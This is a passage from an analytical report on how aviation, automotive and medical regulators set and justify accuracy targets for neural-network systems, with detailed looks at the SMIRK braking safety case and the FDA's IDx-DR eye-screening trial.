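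The committee has not yet published the standard. The first SAE ballot ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, though that number doesn't measure disagreement, since it may include spelling corrections as well as objections to the method. EUROCAE opened a 45-day consultation in August 2025, when the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. In late 2026, the committee's public page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The seven years of work on this standard are poor support for EUROCAE's claim, in its work programme, that committees can write standards faster than authorities can write regulations in fast-moving fields.

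The texts also differ in scope:

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Techniques | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024; not binding | Mainly supervised learning before service | Levels 1 and 2; initially no DAL A or B |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed 10 March 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept Paper, Issue 3 | Proposal; comments closed 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds Level 3 |
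| ED-324/ARP6983, issue 1 | Draft; target 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning before service | DAL C or equivalent |

EASA's proposals therefore cover more than the standard meant to show manufacturers how to comply. A manufacturer with an unsupervised system could come under the new specifications but would have no industry standard to follow. EUROCAE plans a gap analysis for reinforcement learning by June 2027, and the committee intends to cover this type of learning in issue 2 of the standard.

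### Who chooses the numbers

None of the objectives described above contains an accuracy figure. The applicant derives the figures from the safety assessment of the aircraft system, and the authority accepts or rejects the derivation. SAE International and EUROCAE likewise describe system-level requirements as guiding performance, data quality and the development process.

The taxiway camera shows how much depends on the applicant's assumptions, all of which are invented here. Suppose that a wrong reading which the pilots do not notice is a major failure, with a permitted rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and that the network may use a tenth of this. A flight lasts one hour and passes 20 signs. If the pilots notice 99 of every 100 wrong readings, the permitted probability of an error per sign is

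10⁻⁶ / (0.01 × 20) = 5 × 10⁻⁶

or one sign in 200,000. By the 3/n rule, a test would need 600,000 independent signs without an error. If the pilots notice only nine wrong readings in ten, the permitted error falls to one in two million and the test grows to six million signs. The accuracy target thus depends as much on the pilots as on the camera.

An applicant benefits from assuming that pilots are attentive. EASA's September paper warns that people may trust AI too much, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. An authority that examines only the network's test results would not check the assumed level of pilot attentiveness, which is the most influential number in this example.

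Aviation has long let manufacturers set the targets for their own conventional equipment, and although this is open to criticism, an authority has neither the design data nor the staff to derive a target for every product. The main weakness is that authorities have few comparable products to check a new claim against. An authority that has approved many radio altimeters can recognise an implausible claim about a new one, but it has no such experience with cameras that read signs. It therefore needs enough expertise of its own to challenge the manufacturer's analysis, and EASA's paper includes this among the questions that authorities should ask about themselves.

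### The ceiling at DAL C

EASA and the standards committee currently set the same upper limit on the assurance level of machine learning components. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications whose machine learning components contain no items at DAL A or B. They attribute this to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. SAE International and EUROCAE justify the limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a novel technology.

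There is also a technical reason to stop at DAL C. In DO-178C, DAL A and B differ from C partly in requiring a finer measurement of how much of the code the tests exercise. That measurement reveals almost nothing about a neural network, so the extra rigour has no direct counterpart. If the committee had simply extended its process to DAL A, the designation would have overstated the assurance the process provides.

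Testing cannot fill the gap either. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need one year without a failure to support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour with 95 per cent confidence. It would need 100 years for 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to DAL B, and 10,000 years for 10⁻⁹. The assurance level governs the rigour of the work, and the permitted rate covers the whole failure condition rather than the network alone. But the comparison shows that DAL C is about the most stringent level at which experience in service could reveal within a few years that the assurance process had failed.

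The complaint against the ceiling is that it excludes the most valuable uses. The landing system from the EASA projects, for instance, is within the ceiling when a pilot is flying but not when an autopilot is. The ceiling therefore excludes the network when nobody can land the aircraft without it, for example if the only pilot has lost consciousness. A system that landed safely 99 times in 100 would save almost everyone who would otherwise have died in such cases, even though no test could show that it meets a target of 10⁻⁹.

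This argument is strong for a system that acts only in an emergency, provided the system stays inactive at all other times. A false activation would put a healthy crew at risk on an ordinary flight, so a manufacturer would need a conventional and very reliable switch as well as a good network. The argument is weaker for routine operations, where the alternative is a trained pilot or existing equipment with a good record.

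The ceiling will also conflict with Level 3. EASA's levels describe the relationship between human and machine, while the DAL describes the consequences of failure, so an automated system can have a low DAL if its errors are harmless. But in many flight functions, removing the human makes the same error more serious, as it did for the landing system. EASA is therefore exploring operations without a human present while excluding networks from many of the functions those operations would need. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller lists obstacle detection on delivery pads and "detect and avoid" for drones among the concrete uses.

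Designers may keep a network at DAL C by giving the most critical part of the job to independent conventional equipment. For example, a monitor could compare the position estimated from the camera with GPS and disconnect the camera if they differ. This works less well if the camera is meant for landing without GPS. EASA also does not lower the level just because the network is one component of a larger system, so the applicant would have to show that the monitor catches the network's errors. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect regulators to revisit the restrictions as assurance techniques improve.

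### The FAA's route through individual cases

The FAA began work on machine learning a few years after EASA and chose to learn from actual applications before writing general guidance. After meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, it published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the roadmap keeps AI within the existing certification system unless existing methods are clearly insufficient. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service, and directs the first approvals to learned AI. It favours starting with functions of low criticality, such as advice at DAL D, and gaining early experience in lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. The FAA also insists that designers are responsible and warns against treating AI as a person.

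The first worked case came from Collins Aerospace, the employer of one of the three authors. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function because a bad suggestion does little harm and the pilot makes the decision. The company described the network, its ODD, the origin of the training data and the training procedure, and submitted test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules and recorded the method in an Issue Paper, which the FAA uses for novel questions in a particular project. The method applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

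In a concrete case, both sides must agree on what counts as enough evidence, which general objectives can leave vague. But a case involving a DAL D function that advises on altitude gives little guidance for a DAL C camera. An agreement reached in one project is also a less secure basis for another manufacturer's investment than a published standard. The FAA intends to rely on industry standards too, so the delay to ED-324/ARP6983 affects both Europe and the United States.

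The FAA has since looked well beyond the first step in its roadmap. Its 2026 study of a runway alignment system, mentioned in the previous section, develops a form of argument that an applicant could use for a network at DAL A, the level that EASA and the industry standard currently exclude. The study does not approve a product. If an applicant succeeded with this argument in the United States, European authorities would have to decide whether to accept a system that their own guidance rules out. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend working towards common rules, or at least a practical way for the two approaches to coexist.

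## Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800 and a published pedestrian-braking safety case

Carmakers, like aircraft manufacturers, set most of the accuracy targets for their own networks and seldom publish them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides a rare public example. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. Its developers, a group of Swedish researchers and companies, released the requirements, data, test results and complete safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car.

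### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead, and software calculates how soon the car would hit each one. If the time is less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a detector, a network with about 7.5 million parameters that draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. If they do, and the result passes a few plausibility rules, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in midair, the car brakes with full force.

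The second network, the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, compresses the picture into 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds it from them. Because it was trained only on the development images, it rebuilds similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. When the average squared error in the rebuilt picture exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and leaves the braking to the driver. A rejected object stays rejected for the rest of the encounter. SMIRK skips this check for objects less than 10 metres away, because at that range the network could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people.

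The developers kept the ODD as simple as they could. The car drives on a rural road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

### AMLAS: from a hazard to a requirement on the network

SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces part of the safety case. Even for SMIRK's minimal ODD, following the method meant producing 34 documents, datasets and other items.

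In the first stage, scoping, engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must help meet. SMIRK has one such requirement, which is to start emergency braking if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Participants in a hazard workshop identified two ways the system could violate it. The car could fail to brake for a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake when there is no pedestrian, which the developers call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

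The second stage turns the hazards into requirements on the network. To prevent missed pedestrians, the network must identify them "in all valid scenarios" when a collision is less than four seconds away. To prevent ghost braking, it must reject input unlike the training data. Hawkins and colleagues also require measurable targets for performance and robustness, which experts then review or test in simulation. SMIRK gives numbers for performance, but for robustness it requires only that the network identify upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size and appearance.

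Third, SMIRK has 20 data requirements, grouped under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, the images must show pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, from every angle, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h, and sometimes partly hidden. The labelled box around each pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension.

Scripts generated the images in the simulator. Eight characters from its catalogue appear in 616 scenes each, and five plain shapes, such as a cone and a cube, in 20 scenes each. The proportions of men, women and children roughly follow those among pedestrians killed in Sweden, with extra women to reduce a possible bias. AMLAS requires separate datasets for development, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification. The SMIRK team divided the images by character, which is stricter than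 dividing them at random. The team trained the detector on images of two men and a woman, and used a different woman, a child and a male road worker for the final test.

In the fourth stage, the developers train candidate networks, record the reasons for their choices and test the best candidate themselves. In the fifth stage, people who did not build the network verify it with data the developers must not see. Hawkins and colleagues want the verifiers to look for realistic ways of making the network fail. Engineers from a separate company did the verification for SMIRK. AMLAS also allows formal verification as evidence, but the SMIRK team relied on tests.

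In the last stage, deployment, the developers test the network inside the complete system, make sure the system can detect when an assumption such as daylight no longer holds, and log erroneous behaviour. If there is a failure at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one, even as far back as the requirements.

### What the tests found

The verification set contained 208,884 images. Borg and colleagues measured the pedestrian detector alone and then together with the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, since SMIRK uses the two together.

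| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process at least ten images a second, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds.

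"Accuracy" here means the number of pedestrians found divided by the total number of images, including 5,880 that show no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3 per cent. With the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, SMIRK found 98 per cent of the pedestrians within 80 metres.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but they report the results against a limit of 3 per cent and do not explain the change. The complete system, at 2.3 per cent, meets only the looser limit.

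SMIRK also did much worse on images of the road worker than its averages suggest. The OOD detector rejected every cube and pyramid, as intended, but it also rejected many pedestrians whom the first network had found. This raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, and almost all the additional misses were of the road worker. Across all distances, misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87.

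The miss rate for the road worker within 50 metres, calculated from the counts Borg and colleagues report, is about 9 per cent, above the limit of 7 per cent. The child accounts for 249 of the 2,927 misses and the woman for at most 87. That leaves at least 2,591 for the road worker, out of about 29,000 images of him at that distance. None of the three characters in the training data was a road worker, which probably explains why the OOD detector flagged him as unfamiliar. Since a rejected object stays rejected, one such error can prevent SMIRK from braking at all. However, it did brake for him in the four basic driving scenarios in which he appeared.

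Results were worse still for pedestrians at the edge of the image, where SMIRK missed 22 per cent and the detector alone missed 16 per cent. Only 1,031 images were of this kind, too few to affect the average, but they probably show people close to the car who are just entering or leaving its view. Borg and colleagues recorded the weakness in the log of erroneous behaviour and described it as expected. It did not count as a failure because the robustness requirements set no numerical targets.

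The size of the test is also misleading, because the 208,884 images show only three characters and are weak evidence of how well SMIRK would recognise anyone else. Borg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for non-pedestrian objects. A simulated scene contains only what somebody adds to it, and these tests included cubes and pyramids but no dogs, bins or road signs.

Finally, the developers tested the complete system in 25 driving scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a plain shape. They chose the scenarios from 2,754 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a fast car and a child, occurred at least once. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It started braking for every pedestrian at the first opportunity but still hit two of them, although the network had worked correctly in both cases. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which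 was travelling at 16 metres per second and had hardly slowed when it hit them. In the other, braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3 metres per second before the collision.

### Where SMIRK's numbers came from

Several of the requirements come from an earlier study of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. The others have different origins:

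| Number | Origin | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy | An example in AMLAS | None in AMLAS; the SMIRK team checked it in a feasibility analysis and system tests |
| 7% misses, 0.1% false positives | "Inspired by" another earlier study | None |
| 50 m | Gauerhof and colleagues | Distance needed to stop comfortably from 60 km/h |
| One miss in five images | Gauerhof and colleagues | Later software ignores a change in a single image |
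| 50 cm position error | Gauerhof and colleagues | Judged to leave a sufficient safety margin |
| 4 seconds to collision | The braking system on which SMIRK's design is based | Checked against braking distances |

The distances and times have a physical basis, though not always a sound one. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking slows a car by 20 km/h every second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h stops in three seconds. Its average speed while braking is 30 km/h, so it stops in 25 metres. The 50 metres in the requirement is how far the car would travel in three seconds without braking. The extra 25 metres is on the safe side and leaves room for a delay in reacting, but the discrepancy shows that even the best-justified number received little checking.

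The SMIRK team adopted the five-image rule from an earlier study whose camera took 30 images a second, so five images covered a sixth of a second. SMIRK's camera takes ten images a second, so five images cover half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

The error rates have no such basis. Hawkins and colleagues offer 93 per cent only to illustrate what a performance requirement looks like. Checking that SMIRK can reach it shows that the target is achievable, not that it is safe. Under AMLAS, the system's safety requirements should state what risk is acceptable, based for example on an existing system or expert judgement. SMIRK's requirement to brake "if and only if" a collision is imminent does not state an acceptable risk, so the team had nothing from which to derive the reduction from "all valid scenarios" to 93 per cent.

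In SMIRK's defence, it is a demonstrator, and it assists a driver who remains responsible for braking. A driver who would have missed a pedestrian is better off with a system that detects 93 per cent of pedestrians than without one. This does not justify the limit on false positives, because ghost braking is a danger that the system itself creates. The limit is also less strict than it appears, because about 96 per cent of the test images within 80 metres show a pedestrian. False positives in 0.1 per cent of all images could therefore mean false positives in 2.7 per cent of the images without a pedestrian.

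### ISO/PAS 8800 and the standards beside it

Car manufacturers already had two safety standards to follow. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers malfunctions such as a broken cable or a programming error. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers cases where nothing is broken but the design is inadequate for some situation, as when SMIRK rejects the road worker. Under ISO 21448, developers first test known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

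ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. It applies to safety-related systems in mass-produced road vehicles, except mopeds, and concentrates on machine learning. In the introduction to the August 2024 draft, ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. The controller does not need to interpret its surroundings, so ISO/PAS 8800 applies to it but ISO 21448 does not.

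A manufacturer first has to decide which parts of a system ISO/PAS 8800 covers. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) does this for a network that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. It applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the network and the AI system around it, and ISO 26262 to the rest of the development. ISO 21448 is not needed because the system has no complex sensors.

The next step is to derive safety requirements for the AI system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), which applies the document to automated driving, developers should draw on the following:

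- what the function has to do, and the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers have assigned to the AI system;
- the definition of the input space, meaning all the inputs the system may receive;
- the properties an AI system needs in order to be safe;
- safety analyses of the system and weaknesses found in operation.

In the draft, developers then refine the input space, limit how often inadequate outputs occur, and design the metrics and thresholds. For SMIRK, they could refine the input space by listing road workers as a separate group with its own limit on missed detections.

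The dataset life cycle follows the same pattern as component development. It begins with a safety analysis of the dataset, which leads to requirements, a design and the finished data. The developers then verify and validate the dataset and maintain it while the system is in use. SMIRK had detailed data requirements, but they came mainly from the earlier pedestrian study. If its developers had started from possible harms, they could have considered which people were missing from the training data and what would happen if the car met one of them. Road workers would be an obvious group to check for, because they work beside moving traffic.

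ISO/PAS 8800 allows some errors to remain as long as they do not create unreasonable risk, and it classifies errors by their effect on safety. Developers can reduce the risk with redundant components or monitoring, and they justify the remaining risk with numerical targets and qualitative arguments. Once the vehicles are on the road, developers collect data, reassess the risk and, if necessary, retrain the network and have it approved again.

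ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how many errors are acceptable. ISO explains that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the product or the process. The document also leaves hazard and risk analysis to the older standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this approach assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its components. It argues that the older standards do not provide this conversion for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but may ask the driver to take over. SMIRK has the same gap, although it is a much simpler system and its developers used a different method.

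*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor ISO 21448 fully covers large language models in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short passages on value alignment, which concerns whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The paper treats latency, the delay before a model responds, mainly as a problem for ISO 21448.

ISO has classed ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. The form of the revision is unclear, because the two preliminary projects listed as its successors, 8800-1 and 8800-2, are both marked as abandoned.

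### Targets for the whole vehicle

Regulators can avoid the problem of component error rates by setting a target for the vehicle instead. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, does this for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation provides a model of a "competent and careful" human driver for deciding which collisions are preventable.

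In the model, a car in the next lane counts as a possible danger once it has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car travelling at 30 km/h starts to cut in ahead of it. The gap closes at 8.3 metres per second, so it shrinks by 9.6 metres during the 1.15 seconds before the model driver brakes. It shrinks by another 4.5 metres while the braking force builds up, and by 2.4 metres more before the speeds are equal. The model driver therefore avoids a collision if the initial gap was more than about 16.5 metres. The automated car must also avoid a collision if the initial gap was 20 metres, but a collision from a gap of 10 metres counts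 as unpreventable under the model.

The regulation also requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in front of it in plain view at up to 5 km/h. It does not specify how many images the pedestrian detector may get wrong. The manufacturer can use any combination of cameras, radar and software that makes the car stop in time.

A broader regulation covers automated driving systems in general, including driverless vehicles, but it was not yet in force in early December. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries concerned on 30 July. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. According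 to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

To have a system accepted, manufacturers must present a safety case showing that it poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have a safety management system, which covers how the company handles safety. A parallel UN technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. A test of "unreasonable" risk leaves far more to judgement than comparison with a model driver whose reaction time is set in hundredths of a second, but a model of motorway driving would be of little use for a driverless taxi in a city. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but described them as the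 start of an evolving framework, not final proof that the technology is safe.

### Component targets against vehicle-level targets

The case for a vehicle-level target is that it concerns the harm itself. SMIRK's network recognised both of the pedestrians whom the car went on to hit, so a component target would have missed the problem. A component target can also penalise detections that would lead to the right decision. Borg and colleagues count a detection as a false positive if the predicted and correct boxes share less than half of their combined area. Many of SMIRK's remaining false positives were distant children with badly fitting boxes, and braking for them would have been right.

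However, vehicle-level tests are slow and expensive, so developers run few of them. SMIRK's developers evaluated more than 200,000 verification images but only 38 basic driving scenarios. Even if the 25 scenarios with a pedestrian had been a random sample of real encounters and SMIRK had started to brake in all of them, the upper bound on its rate of failing to do so would be about 11 per cent, by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule. The results would also not have explained why SMIRK might fail. The counts for individual groups of images revealed the problem with the road worker, even though every driving scenario with him ended well.

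The model driver in Regulation 157 also leaves open how often failures may happen. It determines only which collisions count as failures. The model driver detects every car that drifts out of its lane, whereas a network will occasionally miss one. Strictly read, the regulation permits no such failures, but no finite number of tests can confirm that there are none. Somebody still has to choose a tolerable failure rate and work out what it means for the network.

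SMIRK's limit on false positives shows what this would involve. The numbers here are invented. Suppose society would accept one case of ghost braking in 100,000 hours of driving, and that the radar reports two harmless objects an hour as being on a collision course. SMIRK may then brake for at most one such object in 200,000, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The car takes up to 40 images of each object in the four seconds before it would reach it, and one false positive is enough to trigger the brakes. If errors on successive images are independent, the permitted rate per image is

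5 × 10⁻⁶ / 40 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷

If the network instead gets either all 40 images wrong or none, the permitted rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶. SMIRK's actual limit of 0.1 per cent is 200 to 8,000 times looser. A different tolerable rate would change the result, but a reviewer could see the assumptions and dispute them.

A component target also needs a metric that reflects how dangerous each error is, and standard detection metrics do this poorly because they treat all errors alike. Across all distances, SMIRK missed pedestrians in 7,017 images. Of these, 4,035 showed the child more than 80 metres away, which is outside the ODD, and about 2,600 showed the road worker, nearly all within 50 metres. Eliminating the misses of the distant child would improve the overall miss rate more, although missing the road worker is far more likely to cause a death. Hawkins and colleagues similarly note that misreading a 40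 mph speed sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks* takes account of this by sorting pedestrian detectors' errors into categories and introducing a filtered version of the log-average miss rate, a standard measure that averages the miss rate over a range of false-alarm rates. The SMIRK team considered the standard version unnecessarily complex for scenes with a single pedestrian and preferred a simpler metric that assessors could understand. This is reasonable for a safety case, and a simple metric can still reflect danger if developers report it separately for each distance and group of people.

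Fraunhofer's *reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* gives a detection rate above 99 per cent as an example of a usual safety expectation and states that current networks do not meet such expectations. Better metrics will not close this performance gap. SMIRK's detector exceeded 99 per cent within 80 metres in a simulator with one pedestrian and perfect weather, but adding the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector reduced the rate to 98 per cent.

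## Medical devices: an eye-screening network and the FDA's requirements

Unlike the aviation and vehicle regulators, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted explicit accuracy figures for a system built on neural networks. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's small blood vessels that can lead to blindness. IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine, and no doctor has to check its results. A staff member in a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye, and within seconds the software reports that it has detected more than mild disease, has not detected it, or cannot judge the images.

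### The trial and its goals

The authorisation rested on one trial, paid for by the manufacturer, IDx. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that ten clinics enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. A separate company locked the software before the trial and withheld the images and results from IDx until the end, so IDx could not tune the system to the test. Partway through, the clinics began to recruit people with poorly controlled blood sugar, because the trial needed enough cases of disease to measure sensitivity. The statisticians corrected the specificity for this change in recruitment.

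IDx had discussed the goals with the FDA beforehand.

| | Success rule: true value must exceed | Goal | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients detected) | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity (share of other patients cleared) | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that IDx-DR exceeded both goals. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2 per cent, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8 per cent, so the true sensitivity could be below the goal of 85 per cent. The trial's formal success rule was easier to meet, since it required only good evidence that sensitivity was above 75 per cent. Detecting about 161 of the 198 patients with the disease would have met this rule, and IDx-DR detected 173. To show that sensitivity was above 85 per cent with the same estimate, the trial would have needed nearly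 900 patients with the disease and more than 3,600 participants in total.

Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 73 are missing from these results. Forty had no complete grading from the experts. If the experts had contradicted IDx-DR on all forty, sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent, with a lower limit of 76.7, which still passes. IDx-DR rejected the images of the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. Leaving these 33 out is reasonable if clinics follow the instructions and retest or refer such patients. If a clinic sent them home instead, sensitivity in practice would be 173 out of 208, or 83 per cent.

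### How experts produced the correct answers

The clinical reference standard is the procedure that determines the correct answer for each patient in a test. In this trial it was much more thorough than IDx-DR's examination. At the same visit, a certified photographer dilated the patient's pupils, took stereoscopic photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, and made an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures retinal thickness. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin, who did not know IDx-DR's results, then graded the photographs on an established severity scale and settled disagreements by majority vote. A patient had "more than mild" disease if the worse eye reached level 35 on the scale or showed macular oedema, a swelling in the centre of the retina.

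The choice of standard strongly affects the result. A nearly identical version of the software achieved 97 per cent sensitivity in a laboratory study, where the experts judged the same images as the software. The version tested in the clinics missed about four times as large a share of cases. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the experts' wider, stereoscopic and better-quality photographs and to the less selective choice of patients.

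Even this standard was imperfect, since OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients and the readers had recognised only six of them from the photographs. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19. Its sensitivity measured against photographs and scans together is 85.9 per cent.

### Why 85 and 82.5 per cent

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, justifies the goals only by saying that they reflect "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". Neither the summary nor the article explains where those requirements came from or derives the goals from the harm caused by a missed case.

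The trial's plan called for at least 149 patients with the disease. With that many, a system whose true sensitivity is 85 per cent has about an 85 per cent chance of showing that its sensitivity exceeds 75 per cent, which is the chance of success the planners wanted. The 85 per cent sensitivity figure was therefore partly an assumption about how well IDx-DR would perform, used to work out how many patients to recruit. The threshold the system had to beat was 75 per cent.

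There is a reasonable argument for accepting figures at this level. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, and in earlier studies ophthalmologists found only 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases as judged by the same severity scale. If half of patients attend an examination that finds 73 per cent of the cases among them, it finds about 36 per cent of all cases. A test that finds 75 per cent of cases among everyone who visits a primary care clinic would about double that.

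The severity of the missed cases also matters. IDx-DR detected every patient at level 43 or above, including all 16 with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. This is reassuring, but with only 16 patients in the proliferative group, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is still 17 per cent.

The FDA considered the risk of a missed case acceptable because retinopathy progresses slowly and later screening offers another chance to find it. Repeating the test soon afterwards would miss mostly the same people, so two screenings would miss more than the 1.6 per cent of cases expected if errors were independent. In a separate study, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each on two cameras, and IDx-DR gave the same result every time for 23 of them. Later screening can find missed cases because the disease becomes more visible over a year, provided the patient returns.

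The FDA also relied on patients continuing to see an eye specialist as usual, even though the case for the device is that many do not. A negative result might persuade some patients to skip an examination they would otherwise have attended, and the trial did not measure this.

### How one authorisation becomes a rule

IDx-DR had no predecessor, so it went through the FDA's De Novo route for new kinds of device. The decision created a category, "retinal diagnostic software device", in class II, the middle of three risk classes. It also set special controls, which are binding requirements for every device in the category. They require manufacturers to:

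- document the software, its hazards and the camera specifications it needs;
- measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use, with a confidence interval for each;
- justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent;
- measure how much results vary with the operator and camera;
- train users and test whether the training works;
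- define which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- publish a summary of the clinical results in the labelling.

The independence requirement addresses the mistake of counting video frames as separate people. None of the controls includes the trial's goals of 85 and 82.5 per cent, so those goals did not become law.

A later manufacturer can instead show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Broadly, the new device must have the same intended use and be at least as safe and effective, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record for AEYE-DS, a competing product, shows that the agency accepted the device under the IDx-DR regulation in November 2022, less than seven months after receiving the application.

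The existing device thus provides an informal target. This gives the FDA flexibility, but small losses in performance could accumulate if each new device is compared with its immediate predecessor. A trial the size of IDx-DR's could not reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 87 per cent from 84 per cent.

IDx's successor, Digital Diagnostics, used the same route for its own update. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that the company tested the new version on data from the original trial and obtained a sensitivity of 87.7 per cent and a specificity of 90.1 per cent. Reusing the data makes the comparison between versions fair, but developers who have already seen a test set can tune later versions to it. This is one reason image collections such as MIDRC withhold some of their data.

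Writing special controls into the published regulations can take years. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two further orders, for software that analyses images from swallowed capsule cameras and software that predicts how tissue will respond to ablation. The FDA had classified both types of software in December 2023.

### Performance after approval

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven retinal-screening algorithms on 311,604 images of 23,724 US veterans from Seattle and Atlanta. All seven were in clinical use somewhere or had regulatory approval. Their sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 per cent and their specificity from 60 to 84 per cent, measured against the original gradings.

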